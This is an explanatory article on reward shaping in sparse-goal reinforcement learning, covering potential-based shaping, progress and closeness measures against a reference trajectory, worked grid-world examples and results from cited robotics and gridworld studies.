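# Reward shaping with progress and closeness to a reference trajectory in sparse-goal environments

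## Sparse goals, reference trajectories and the two measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number, set by the designer, that the agent receives after each action. In many tasks, the only reward the designer can specify with confidence is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so an agent that never succeeds by chance has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards along the way, such as for advancing towards the goal or staying close to a recorded example of success.

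Sparse and delayed rewards are a long-standing problem, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts them among the central obstacles to efficient learning. Many robotics researchers nevertheless train with a reward only for success. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites ten recent examples.

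### The basic terms

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state, and a *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to choose actions. An *episode* is one run from the start to the goal or to a step limit, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in it. These definitions follow *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning.

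The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often make late rewards count for less, by means of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state when the agent follows a given policy. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected return.

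A *sparse reward* is zero except when the agent reaches the goal. A *shaping reward* is any reward the designer adds to it to guide the agent. The *true objective* is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, and it has to be measured separately because an agent can collect shaping rewards without achieving it. In the classical arrangement, as Bahrpeyma describes it, the agent trains on the task reward plus the shaping reward, and the designer evaluates the agent on the task reward alone.

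### A grid with a wall

The example grid has x from 0 to 6 and y from 0 to 4. The agent starts at S = (0,0), the goal is G = (6,0), and a wall fills x = 3 from y = 0 to y = 3. This leaves 31 open cells, including one gap at (3,4).

```
y=4   →  →  →  →  →  →  ↓
y=3   ↑  .  .  #  .  .  ↓
y=2   ↑  .  .  #  .  .  ↓
y=1   ↑  .  .  #  .  .  ↓
y=0   S  .  .  #  .  .  G
  x=  0  1  2  3  4  5  6
```

At each step the agent moves one cell north, east, south or west. A move into the wall or off the edge leaves it where it was. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step.

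The arrows mark the *reference trajectory*, a recorded or planned sequence of states that reaches the goal. It goes 4 cells north, 6 east and 4 south, 14 steps in all. No route can be shorter, since the agent has to cross 6 columns, climb 4 rows to the gap and come down 4 again. The reward arrives on the 14th step, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9¹³, or about 0.254. The return from a 20-step route is 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, so discounting favours the shorter route.

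An agent that picks its moves uniformly at random completes a route in 14 steps about once in 1.2 million attempts. Every shortest route passes through (2,4), (3,4) and (4,4). To get from the start to (2,4), the agent needs 2 moves east and 4 north, which can be ordered in 6!/(2!·4!) = 15 ways. The far side of the wall mirrors the near side and gives another 15, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 shortest routes. There are 4¹⁴ = 268,435,456 possible sequences of 14 moves, or about 1,193,000 for each shortest route. Under this policy, with episodes of 14 steps, the value of the start cell is roughly 0.0000002.

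This figure depends heavily on the step limit. Without the limit, the random agent reaches the goal after about 379 moves on average. (A standard identity between random walks and electrical networks gives this number as twice the 31 open cells, times a resistance of about 6.11 between start and goal.) A small grid where every mistake is reversible is not hard to search if the episodes are long. Tasks become hard when mistakes are final or the required sequence is long and exact. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) illustrates this with a chain of states where one of two actions leads onwards and the other ends the episode. Each extra link halves a random agent's chance of success, so the agent makes 20 correct choices in a row about once in a million episodes.

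### Why learning stalls

Until the first success, the learning algorithm has nothing to work with, and the arithmetic of the common methods makes this quite literal. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward plus the discounted best estimate at the next state s′:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

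If every estimate starts at 0 and every reward so far has been 0, the bracket is 0 and the estimates don't change. All actions stay tied, so the agent keeps choosing at random. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat derive this behaviour in *Reward function and initial values* for a maze with reward 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the return, do no better. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) describes the return under a sparse reward as mostly flat across those parameters. The gradient is close to zero, so sampling noise dominates the updates and the parameters follow a random walk that may never reach a useful region.

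Sparse rewards do not always prevent an agent from learning, though. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, showed that goal search which earlier work had thought exponential becomes tractable if each action carries a penalty or the initial value estimates are changed. With a reward of −1 per step, every action the agent has tried looks worse than the untried ones, so it tries those next. Q-learning then takes on the order of n³ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of states and each action has a fixed result (Koenig and Simmons, *Exploration with and without a Map*). This helps in a grid of 31 cells, but much less with a robot hand, whose joint angles and speeds give it a practically unlimited number of states.

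Evidence from larger tasks is similarly mixed. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) found many environments that an agent can solve by estimating the returns of a random policy and then improving on it by looking ahead a few steps or none. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, removed the shaping rewards from standard simulated robot tasks and scored the trained policies in unshaped versions of them. The score fell from 38,777 to 0 on AllegroHand, a robot hand, but only from 7,554 to 5,237 on Humanoid. In the long-horizon tasks of *DISCOVER* (2025), even methods that add a curiosity bonus never reached the target within the episode limit, although that comparison comes from the developers of a rival method. It therefore makes sense for a designer to try the sparse reward alone before adding to it.

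### Progress and closeness

If a sparse goal reward fails, the obvious addition is a reward for getting nearer to the goal. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) points out that in navigation, rewarding progress correctly requires the designer to be able to compute the shortest path to the goal. A designer who can do that from every position has more or less solved the task. A reference trajectory is a substitute that is easier to provide, since it shows one route from one starting point.

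A reference trajectory supports two measures. *Progress* is how far the agent has advanced towards the goal, either directly or along the reference trajectory. *Closeness* is how near the agent's state is to a matched state of the reference trajectory. On the grid, progress is the share of the 14 steps that the agent no longer has to make. The matched state is the nearest reference cell, with distance counted in cells as if the wall were absent.

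Agent A walks two cells north and then pushes against the western edge for the rest of the episode. Agent B takes another of the 225 shortest routes: 2 east, 4 north, 2 east, 4 south and 2 east.

| Steps taken | A: cell | A: progress | A: distance from reference | B: cell | B: progress | B: distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0,2) | 2/14 | 0 | (2,0) | 2/14 | 2 |
| 4 | (0,2) | 2/14 | 0 | (2,2) | 4/14 | 2 |
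| 8 | (0,2) | 2/14 | 0 | (4,4) | 8/14 | 0 |
| 12 | (0,2) | 2/14 | 0 | (4,0) | 12/14 | 2 |
| 14 | (0,2) | 2/14 | 0 | (6,0) | 14/14 | 0 |

Agent A has perfect closeness throughout but makes no progress, while Agent B spends most of its time off the reference and reaches the goal as fast as possible. If each step that ends on a reference cell earned a reward of 1, A would collect 14 over these 14 steps, and B would collect 4, plus 1 for the goal. A careless closeness reward can therefore turn a sparse problem into a deceptive one. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls a reward *deceptive* if it gives misleading feedback about the overall objective, and ranks deceptive problems as harder than sparse ones.

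The measures also depend on the reference. This one is a shortest path, so progress along it matches progress straight to the goal at every cell on it. If the reference had a detour, the two would not always match, because an agent that took the shortcut would be nearer the goal without having covered the recorded steps.

Closeness is still useful, especially when it matters how the agent reaches the goal or when most other routes end badly. Robot controllers that imitate motion rely on it heavily. *Direct Dynamic Retargeting for Humanoid Imitation Learning from Videos* (2026) also separates place in the reference motion from closeness to it. The policy receives the place as a *phase*, a number from 0 to 1, and the reward depends on how closely the robot matches the reference in joint positions and speeds, body pose and speed, and hand and foot positions.

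### Where a reference comes from

**Human demonstration.** A person can drive the robot by remote control, which produces a log of the robot's own states and commands. Park and colleagues note that the labour this takes scales with the amount of data. Motion capture is easier for the demonstrator, but it records how a human body moved without the forces that moved it. The designer must then *retarget* the motion, or fit it to a robot with different limbs and strength. According to *Shooting for Contact* (2026), retargeting can produce feet that slide, bodies that sink into the ground or collide with themselves, and movements that would need impossible torques.

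It is unclear how much it matters whether the robot can physically perform the reference motion. For the two-legged robot Cassie, *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) used a library of 1,331 optimised gaits for walking, motion capture for running and a hand-made animation for jumping, and did not correct the last two for the robot's dynamics. *OPT-Mimic* (2022), which studied fast movements of four-legged robots, reports that an optimised reference was crucial both for learning and for transfer to the real robot. A closeness reward depends only on the distance to the reference, so an agent can sometimes approximately follow a motion that it cannot perform exactly, but this becomes a problem when the task requires the impossible part.

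A planner computes the reference trajectory from a model of the environment. On the grid, a simple search over the map immediately returns a 14-step route. For robots, the planned trajectories in *Opt2Skill* (2024) include joint torques and contact forces, which demonstrations of movement alone often lack. *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2023) takes its references from a controller built for the same robot, so they need no retargeting. A planner can't account for anything missing from its model, such as a loose tile or a worn motor. According to *FORGE* (2026), classical planning pipelines also tend to need precomputed gaits and a separate policy for each task, which makes it hard for a robot to switch between behaviours.

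Mu and Su (2023), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*, count learned policies among the possible demonstrators, and the log of an agent's own earlier success can serve the same purpose. The log records states, actions and rewards in the same form the agent encounters them, but it doesn't show which steps mattered. A random agent's first success on the grid takes 379 moves on average, when 14 would be enough, so a designer who used the whole log would reward the agent for retracing its wandering. This approach also requires an agent to have reached the goal at least once.

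Video is the most plentiful source of reference trajectories, but it carries the least information. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that videos of human activity show motion, contact, changes in objects and the order of events, but contain no commands a robot could execute. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) adds that they also don't record the body's own sense of its position and movement. The missing commands are a serious problem for copying behaviour but matter less for the two measures, since progress and closeness both compare states, and a designer can train a model to estimate progress from images. The harder problem is deciding when a frame showing a human hand and a camera image of a robot gripper show the same state.

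### The designer's decisions

The work runs roughly in this order. The designer states the true objective, writes the sparse reward and checks whether an agent can learn from it unaided. If not, the designer obtains a reference trajectory, chooses a measure of progress and a rule for finding the agent's place on the reference, and then decides how to measure closeness and how much to reward progress and closeness. A common way to reward progress is to assign each state a number, called a potential, and use the change in potential from step to step as the shaping reward. The designer must also decide how to handle effects that the goal does not cover. The designer then trains the agent and tests it without the shaping rewards. In the loop that Park and colleagues describe, the designer also revises the shaping based on that test.

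## Measuring progress towards the goal

Progress on the grid, measured in steps, runs from 0 at the start to 14 at the goal. The designer has to turn this number into a reward, and the chosen rule can determine whether the agent learns the task at all.

### Three ways to pay

The designer can reward the agent at every step with its current level of progress. Another option is to give a reward of 1 for each forward move and nothing for a backward one. A third is to reward the change in both directions, so that a backward move subtracts as much as a forward move adds. The table shows the total progress reward for three behaviours in episodes of at most 200 steps, without discounting and excluding the reward of 1 at the goal.

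| Behaviour | Level at every step | Forward moves only | Change in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in 14 steps | 105 | 14 | 14 |
| Steps back and forth beside the start | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Stops at (6,1), one step short of the goal | 2,522 | 13 | 13 |

Rewarding the agent for its level of progress gives it a reason to stay near the goal without entering it. At (6,1) it can push against the eastern edge and collect 13 at every step. Entering the goal earns 14 once, plus 1 for success, and ends the episode. A designer could instead penalize the agent at every step for its remaining distance. This would encourage the agent to end the episode quickly, whether or not it reached the goal. If a pit beside the start ended the episode without a penalty, falling in would incur none, while the shortest route to the goal would incur a total penalty of 13 + 12 + … + 0 = 91.

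Rewarding forward moves without penalizing backward ones lets the agent collect reward for the same advance repeatedly. An agent that alternates between the start and the cell north of it makes 100 forward moves in 200 steps and earns 100, while finishing earns 14. Discounting doesn't remove the problem. With γ = 0.99, an agent at (6,1) gains 2 by entering the goal and about 50 by stepping back and forth forever.

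In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The agent was rewarded for the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not punished for the rest.

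Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, isolate the effect of how progress is rewarded. They trained agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, on two 9 × 9 grids, each divided by a line with a single opening. In one grid the line is a wall, and in the other it is lava, which ends the episode on contact. When agents were rewarded for reducing their straight-line distance to the goal but not penalized for increasing it, none of 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test episode. With an equal penalty for moving away, 17 of 20 runs learned.

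### Potential-based shaping

Payment in both directions needs one correction when the agent discounts its rewards. A gain of 1 now counts for more than a loss of 1 on the next step, so each step forward and back would still leave a profit of 1 − γ. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the form that removes this profit. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is

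F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, the potentials in between cancel, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. Suppose Φ is minus the number of steps left on the shortest route, so that the start has −14 and the goal has 0. Every route that reaches the goal then collects 14 in shaping rewards, whether it takes 14 steps or 140. An agent that wanders forever also collects 14, because γᵀ shrinks towards 0. Only the goal reward therefore separates good behaviour from bad.

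The proof that optimal policies survive starts from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values available one step later. Let Q\*(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let E stand for the average over possible next states:

Q\*(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′,a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, it can move inside the maximum:

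Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q\*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

The middle terms on the right are the shaping reward F. If Q̂ stands for Q\* − Φ, the line becomes

Q̂(s,a) = E[r + F + γ max Q̂(s′,a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal values of the shaped task. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, as Klassen notes, so a policy that is nearly optimal in one task is nearly optimal in the other.

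If shaping doesn't change how policies rank, it can help only by giving the learner information earlier. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates from the same experience as a learner that gets no shaping reward but starts with the potential Φ added to its value estimates.

### How far the guarantee reaches

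Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. For any shaping reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state but does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment and some task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one. The designer fixes the bonus first, and the environment is then chosen to break it.

The converse still allows other bonuses to be harmless in particular environments. On a one-way track, for example, an agent can't repeat an advance, so a forward-only bonus does no harm. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives another exception, a bonus with the same expected value for every state and action, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged in a task that never ends. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result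 to the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task. A designer who doesn't know the environment is therefore limited to potential-based bonuses and rescaling the whole reward, but knowing it allows other changes. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already published a result similar to the sufficient half of the theorem in 1975.

Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state in which no more reward is available. The example grid violates this assumption because an agent can push against a wall forever.

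### Choosing the potential

The theorem allows any bounded Φ, including one that doesn't help learning. The ideal choice is the optimal value function V\*, the value of each state under the best policy. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that when Φ = V\*, the shaped reward is exactly 0 for every optimal action and negative for every other action. In practice, Φ is only an estimate of V\*.

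The potential function Φ is usually based on distance to the goal. Ng and colleagues used a grid without walls, where each step gave a reward of −1 and the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They counted the rows and columns between the agent and the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves, and used the negative of the result as Φ. They report that potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time.

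With no walls, counting rows and columns gives the length of the shortest route. Walls break the connection between how near the goal looks and how soon the agent can get there, as four cells of the example grid show:

| Cell | Straight-line distance to goal | Shortest route to goal |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the start | 6 | 14 |
| (2,0), at the foot of the wall | 4 | 12 |
| (0,4), the corner on the reference trajectory | 7.21 | 10 |
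| (3,4), the gap | 5 | 7 |

By straight-line distance, the dead end at (2,0) is closer to the goal than the corner at (0,4), but the agent can reach the goal from the corner in two fewer steps. To reach the goal from (2,0), the agent must climb the full height of the wall, and at first each step up increases its straight-line distance to the goal.

When distances are hard to compute, the designer can count completed subgoals. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. Klassen gives their potential as

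Φ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals the agent has completed and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. The 0.5 treats the agent as halfway to its next subgoal. If t were 50, each flag would raise the potential by 10. The researchers also had to add the collected flags to the state, because a cell that the agent crosses with two flags needs a different potential from the same cell with none.

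On the example grid, passing the gap could serve as the only subgoal. The same reasoning with two stages and t = 14 gives a potential of −10.5 before the wall and −3.5 beyond it. Crossing earns a shaping reward of about 7, and going back brings a penalty of about 7. But every move within the near side earns the same shaping reward, so the agent gets no help finding the gap. A designer would have to add subgoals along the way, such as the corner at (0,4), and a long enough list of them amounts to a reference trajectory.

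### Why a learner can still get stuck

The theorem holds for straight-line distance too, even though this potential leads the agent to the foot of the wall. The shaping rewards at (2,0) show how both can be true. They use γ = 0.99 and take Φ as minus the distance:

| Move from (2,0) | Reward with straight-line Φ | Reward with shortest-path Φ |
|---|---|---|
| North, the correct move | −0.08 | +1.11 |
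| East, into the wall | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| West | −0.95 | −0.87 |

With the straight-line potential, an agent that pushes against the wall forever collects 0.04 at every step, for a discounted total of 4. An agent that climbs to the gap and takes the shortest route to the goal also collects 4 in shaping rewards, plus the goal reward, worth 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90. North is therefore the better move, as the theorem guarantees.

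The learner can't learn this until it has reached the goal at least once. To get there, it has to make four moves north whose shaping rewards add up to −1.46, while staying at the wall keeps earning it reward. If it mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value so far, it turns back. The theorem compares the returns of whole policies and doesn't cover which policies a learner will try. The shortest-path potential avoids this problem because the correct move has the highest immediate reward in every cell.

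To measure the difference, Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents that could see either 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around them. They did ten training runs of 3 million steps for each combination of task, view and reward. The agents never saw the full map, which the researchers used only to compute the potentials. The numbers below are success rates averaged over all of training, so faster learning gives a higher number.

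| Task and view | Sparse reward only | Straight-line Φ | Shortest-path Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the lava task, the sparse-reward agents mostly failed because they couldn't find the opening. With the larger view, they had not crossed the line in 88% of the episodes in which they ran out of time. The shortest-path potential leads through the opening, and it helped with both views, although its advantage over the sparse reward at 7 × 7 was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0499). Straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit there. In the wall task, the sparse reward was already enough, so shaping could add little. With the smaller view, 3 of the 10 shortest-path runs never learned.

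This evidence comes from one algorithm on two small grids. A drone study by Zhang and colleagues, which Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite, found a similar result. At 9 metres per second, the drone succeeded in 43.75% of flights with shortest-path distance and in none with straight-line distance. The drone's reward was not exactly potential-based, so the result is better evidence about distances than about potentials.

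### Where the episode ends

The telescoped sum contains the term γᵀΦ(s_T), the potential of the last state discounted by γᵀ. If episodes can end in different states, this term can change which policy is best. Grześ gives an example with two final states, each reachable in one step from a state with potential 0. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, the shaped reward is 990 for entering the first and 109.9 for entering the second, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no reward. This happens whenever γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.1).

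Cancelling the shaping reward on the final step doesn't solve the problem, since the same misleading difference could occur one step earlier. Grześ derives a remedy that sets the potential itself to 0 in every state where an episode ends. Bahrpeyma treats this as a later addition to the 1999 theorem.

If Φ is the progress measure from 0 to 14 on the example grid, the rule means the goal must have potential 0, where the designer might have expected 14. The last step, from (6,1) into the goal, then gives a shaping reward of −13, plus the 1 for success. This correctly cancels the shaping reward collected on the way, but it makes the goal look bad to an inexperienced learner. Setting Φ to minus the remaining distance avoids this, because the potential then rises to 0 at the goal anyway.

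But a negative potential also rewards the agent for ending an episode somewhere other than the goal. If Φ is −14 at the start and there is a pit next to it, falling in earns +14 immediately, while a step along the correct route earns 1.13. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards are worth the same either way, and only reaching the goal earns the goal reward, so the optimal policy still avoids the pit. An agent early in training has not yet learned that. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar counted the training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps. With the 7 × 7 view, the share was 22.5% under the sparse reward, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the 5 × 5 view, it was 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. In a simulator these deaths only waste time, but in training on a physical robot they would count as damage.

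Episodes can also end at a step limit, which is easier to overlook. Suppose the designer uses the progress measure as Φ and sets it to 0 at the goal, but forgets to do the same at the 200-step limit. An agent that waits at (6,1) until time runs out keeps a leftover of 0.99²⁰⁰ × 13, or about 1.74. Waiting is then the better policy, because an agent that finishes in 14 steps gets only the discounted goal reward, about 0.88.

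The sources disagree about which potential to use when an episode ends at a step limit. Grześ, and later Müller and Kudenko, set the potential to 0 whenever an episode ends, including at a step limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at the limit and argue that the leftover potential term is negligible, because discounting shrinks it to about 4% of its size after their 324 steps.

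The right potential at a time limit depends on how the learning algorithm handles the limit. If it treats the limit as the end of the task, the final potential must be 0. Many algorithms instead add an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing. In the shaped task that estimate is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), which already cancels the potential left over from the shaping rewards, so setting the final potential to 0 would introduce an error.

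### Payment for standing still

As a side effect of discounting, an agent that stays where it is (s′ = s) receives a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ(s). With Φ = −14 at the start and γ = 0.99, this is +0.14 per step. The reward for standing still is largest where the agent is furthest from the goal.

A motionless agent receives 0.14 at every step. This is harmless when rewards are discounted, because the discounted sum over an infinite run is 14, the same shaping total as for an agent that reaches the goal. But designers often watch the undiscounted sum of rewards during training, and choosing an agent by that sum would favour the motionless one. Over 200 steps, it accumulates 28, while an agent on the shortest route accumulates 14.91 in shaping rewards and 1 for the goal.

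Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw the same reversal in the three wall-task runs that never learned. In those runs, episodes that ran out of time collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, against 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal. To test whether this extra reward had caused the failures, they added a constant to the potential everywhere except in final states, so that standing still lost reward instead of gaining it. Two of ten runs still failed to learn, while all ten runs with the sparse reward had succeeded. The extra reward therefore can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that an agent with a small view may struggle to estimate values that depend on its position on a map it can't see, but they did not test this.

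Müller and Kudenko show that a negative potential produces a positive reward for any backward step smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the size of the potential. Suppose a robot is 14 metres from its goal, Φ is minus the distance in metres, and γ = 0.99. If the robot rolls 10 centimetres backwards, it receives −0.99 × 14.1 + 14 = +0.041. It would receive 0.239 for rolling 10 centimetres forwards, so the shaping still favours the right direction, but a learner that has tried only the backward move has been rewarded for it. Positive potentials instead punish small advances. These problems especially affect robots that choose actions many times a second, because each action moves them only a little.

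Dropping γ from the formula and giving Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would remove the reward for standing still, but it would also lose the guarantee. In the earlier example with a pit beside the start and γ = 0.9, falling in earns 14 at once. The shortest route to the goal earns 1 at each of 14 steps, worth 7.71 after discounting, plus 0.25 for the goal, so the best policy is to jump into the pit. With γ restored to the formula, the pit still earns 14, but the route to the goal earns 14.25.

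## Finding the agent's place on a reference trajectory

On the example grid, the designer can count the remaining steps on the map. A designer who has only a reference trajectory usually measures progress by finding the reference point that corresponds to the agent's current state and using that point's number. The grid's reference trajectory has points numbered 0 to 14, so an agent whose state corresponds to point 6 has progress 6. Deciding which point corresponds to which state is the hard part.

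### Same time step and nearest point

The simplest rule compares the agent at step t with reference point t. This makes progress useless as a reward, because the point number rises by 1 per step whatever the agent does. The rule can still support a closeness reward, which would fall for Agent A from the first section as it walks two cells north and then pushes against the edge. At step 8, Agent A is 6 cells from reference point 8 but 0 cells from the nearest reference cell. However, the rule also treats an agent that is late as if it were off the reference path. An agent that waits three steps at the start and then follows the reference exactly stays three cells from its matched point until the reference ends.

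In *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a robot succeeded less often when its reward enforced strict timing. A large pretrained model proposes short stretches of arm movement, and a small second policy follows them while avoiding obstacles. On a task of stowing household objects, the small policy succeeded in 30% of episodes on average when its reward compared each action with the proposed action for the same time step. It succeeded in 63% when it was rewarded for staying near the proposed path, whatever the timing. The first reward also compares actions while the second compares positions and orientations, so timing may not explain the whole gap.

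Nearest-point matching ignores the clock. If the reference points are p₁, p₂, … and the agent is at x, the rule picks the point number

i(x) = argmin ‖x − pᵢ‖

and the progress reward for a move from x to x′ is i(x′) − i(x). In an example from *Efficient Exploration in Constrained Environments with Goal-Oriented Reference Path* (2020), the nearest point changes from number 2 to number 10, for a reward of 8. *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (2021) does the same with a continuous line, projecting the car's position onto the track and rewarding the change in distance along it.

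Some point on the reference is always nearest to the agent, even when the agent is far away, so designers often add a distance threshold. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold to the average distance between consecutive demonstration frames, or roughly one step of movement. An agent within the threshold receives a bonus of αᵏ, where α is a discount and k is the number of steps left in the demonstration from the nearest frame.

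Levy, Saini and Shrivastava (2024), in *WayEx*, use a similar rule with a single demonstration and no record of its actions. Every demonstrated state is a waypoint with its own threshold. In their tasks each step before the goal costs 1, so an agent near waypoint t receives the discounted cost of the remaining demonstration, whose length is L:

r = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(L−t))

An agent outside the threshold receives the same sum over the maximum episode length. With a 50-step demonstration, 150-step episodes and γ = 0.99, a state near waypoint 40 gets −10.5 and a state far from every waypoint gets −78.1. The method then takes the larger of this sum and the learner's discounted value estimate for the next state, so a good route away from the demonstration can still score well. If the agent misses a waypoint's threshold ten times in a row, the threshold grows by 0.001.

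Levy and colleagues tested this on six simulated manipulation tasks and report that it took about half the training time of traditional reinforcement learning. The same learning algorithm failed on three of the tasks with the sparse reward alone. Their method also gradually widens the range of starting positions and goals, and the comparisons don't separate the effect of this from that of the waypoint reward.

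### Jumps and crossings

The nearest reference point can jump even when the agent moves smoothly. On the grid, the agent can walk from (1,2) through (2,2) to (2,3), which brings it 2 steps closer to the goal. Its nearest reference cell changes from (0,2), which is point 2, to (2,4), which is point 6, so it receives a reward of 4. At (2,2) both cells are equally near, so the rule doesn't determine which to use. *An Efficient Generation Method based on Dynamic Curvature of the Reference Curve* (2020) describes both problems for vehicles that follow a curve. One position can have several projections, and the projection can skip a stretch of the curve.

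A path that crosses itself produces much larger jumps. Suppose a reference has 100 points and passes through the same place at points 20 and 70, making a loop in between to fetch a key for a door at the end. An agent follows the reference to the crossing, then turns directly onto the later branch. Its nearest point changes from 20 to 71, so a single step gives it 50 points of progress it hasn't earned. It gains 29 more by walking to the locked door. Its total progress reward is 99, the same as for an agent that fetches the key, but it takes 49 steps instead of 99.

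This jump is an error only because the comparison leaves out the key. If the two visits to the crossing were identical, an agent at point 20 would already be in the same state as the demonstrator at point 70, and the loop would have achieved nothing. The cleanest fix is therefore to compare complete states. Levy and colleagues partly do this by including object positions and gripper speed. A designer who compares camera images or map positions may not know what information they leave out.

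With potential-based shaping, the false jump doesn't change which policy is best, since the nearest point is still a function of the state. But the learner is drawn to the locked door and gets no reward for going back, the same problem as at the foot of the wall. Rewarding only forward moves is worse, because the agent can go back and forth between the two branches and collect about 50 points each time.

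### Moving windows and ordered checkpoints

A moving window prevents the jump by limiting how far the match can advance at once. The algorithm stores the index m of the last matched point. After each move, it searches only points m to m + K and sets m to the one nearest the agent. With m = 20 and K = 10, an agent at the crossing can match only points 20 to 30, so it cannot match point 70.

The window must cover the distance the agent can travel in one step, and it must be shorter than the gap between the trajectory's repeated visits to the same place. An agent that takes a legitimate shortcut can also lose its place. On a straight stretch, m catches up by K points per step, but if the shortcut cuts off a loop, every point in the window may be further from the agent than the current one, in which case m stays where it is for the rest of the episode.

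Zou and colleagues use a window of this kind, but match the agent to the nearest segment between two points. Because the window starts at the current segment, the match can't move backwards. A robot therefore keeps its place when it waits for an obstacle to pass, or goes around it and returns to the trajectory. When the agent's cell appears more than once in the window, *First return, then explore* (2020) uses the first occurrence.

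A coarser solution is to choose some of the reference states as checkpoints and reward the agent once for reaching each in order. The best-known early example is *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on three Atari games in which random play scores almost no points. It placed a checkpoint at every 16th frame of a single gameplay video. A neural network trained on other videos of the game measured the similarity between the agent's screen and a checkpoint, and the agent earned 0.5 when the similarity exceeded a threshold. After the agent reached checkpoint n, only checkpoints n + 1 and n + 2 could earn a reward, so it could miss one and still continue.

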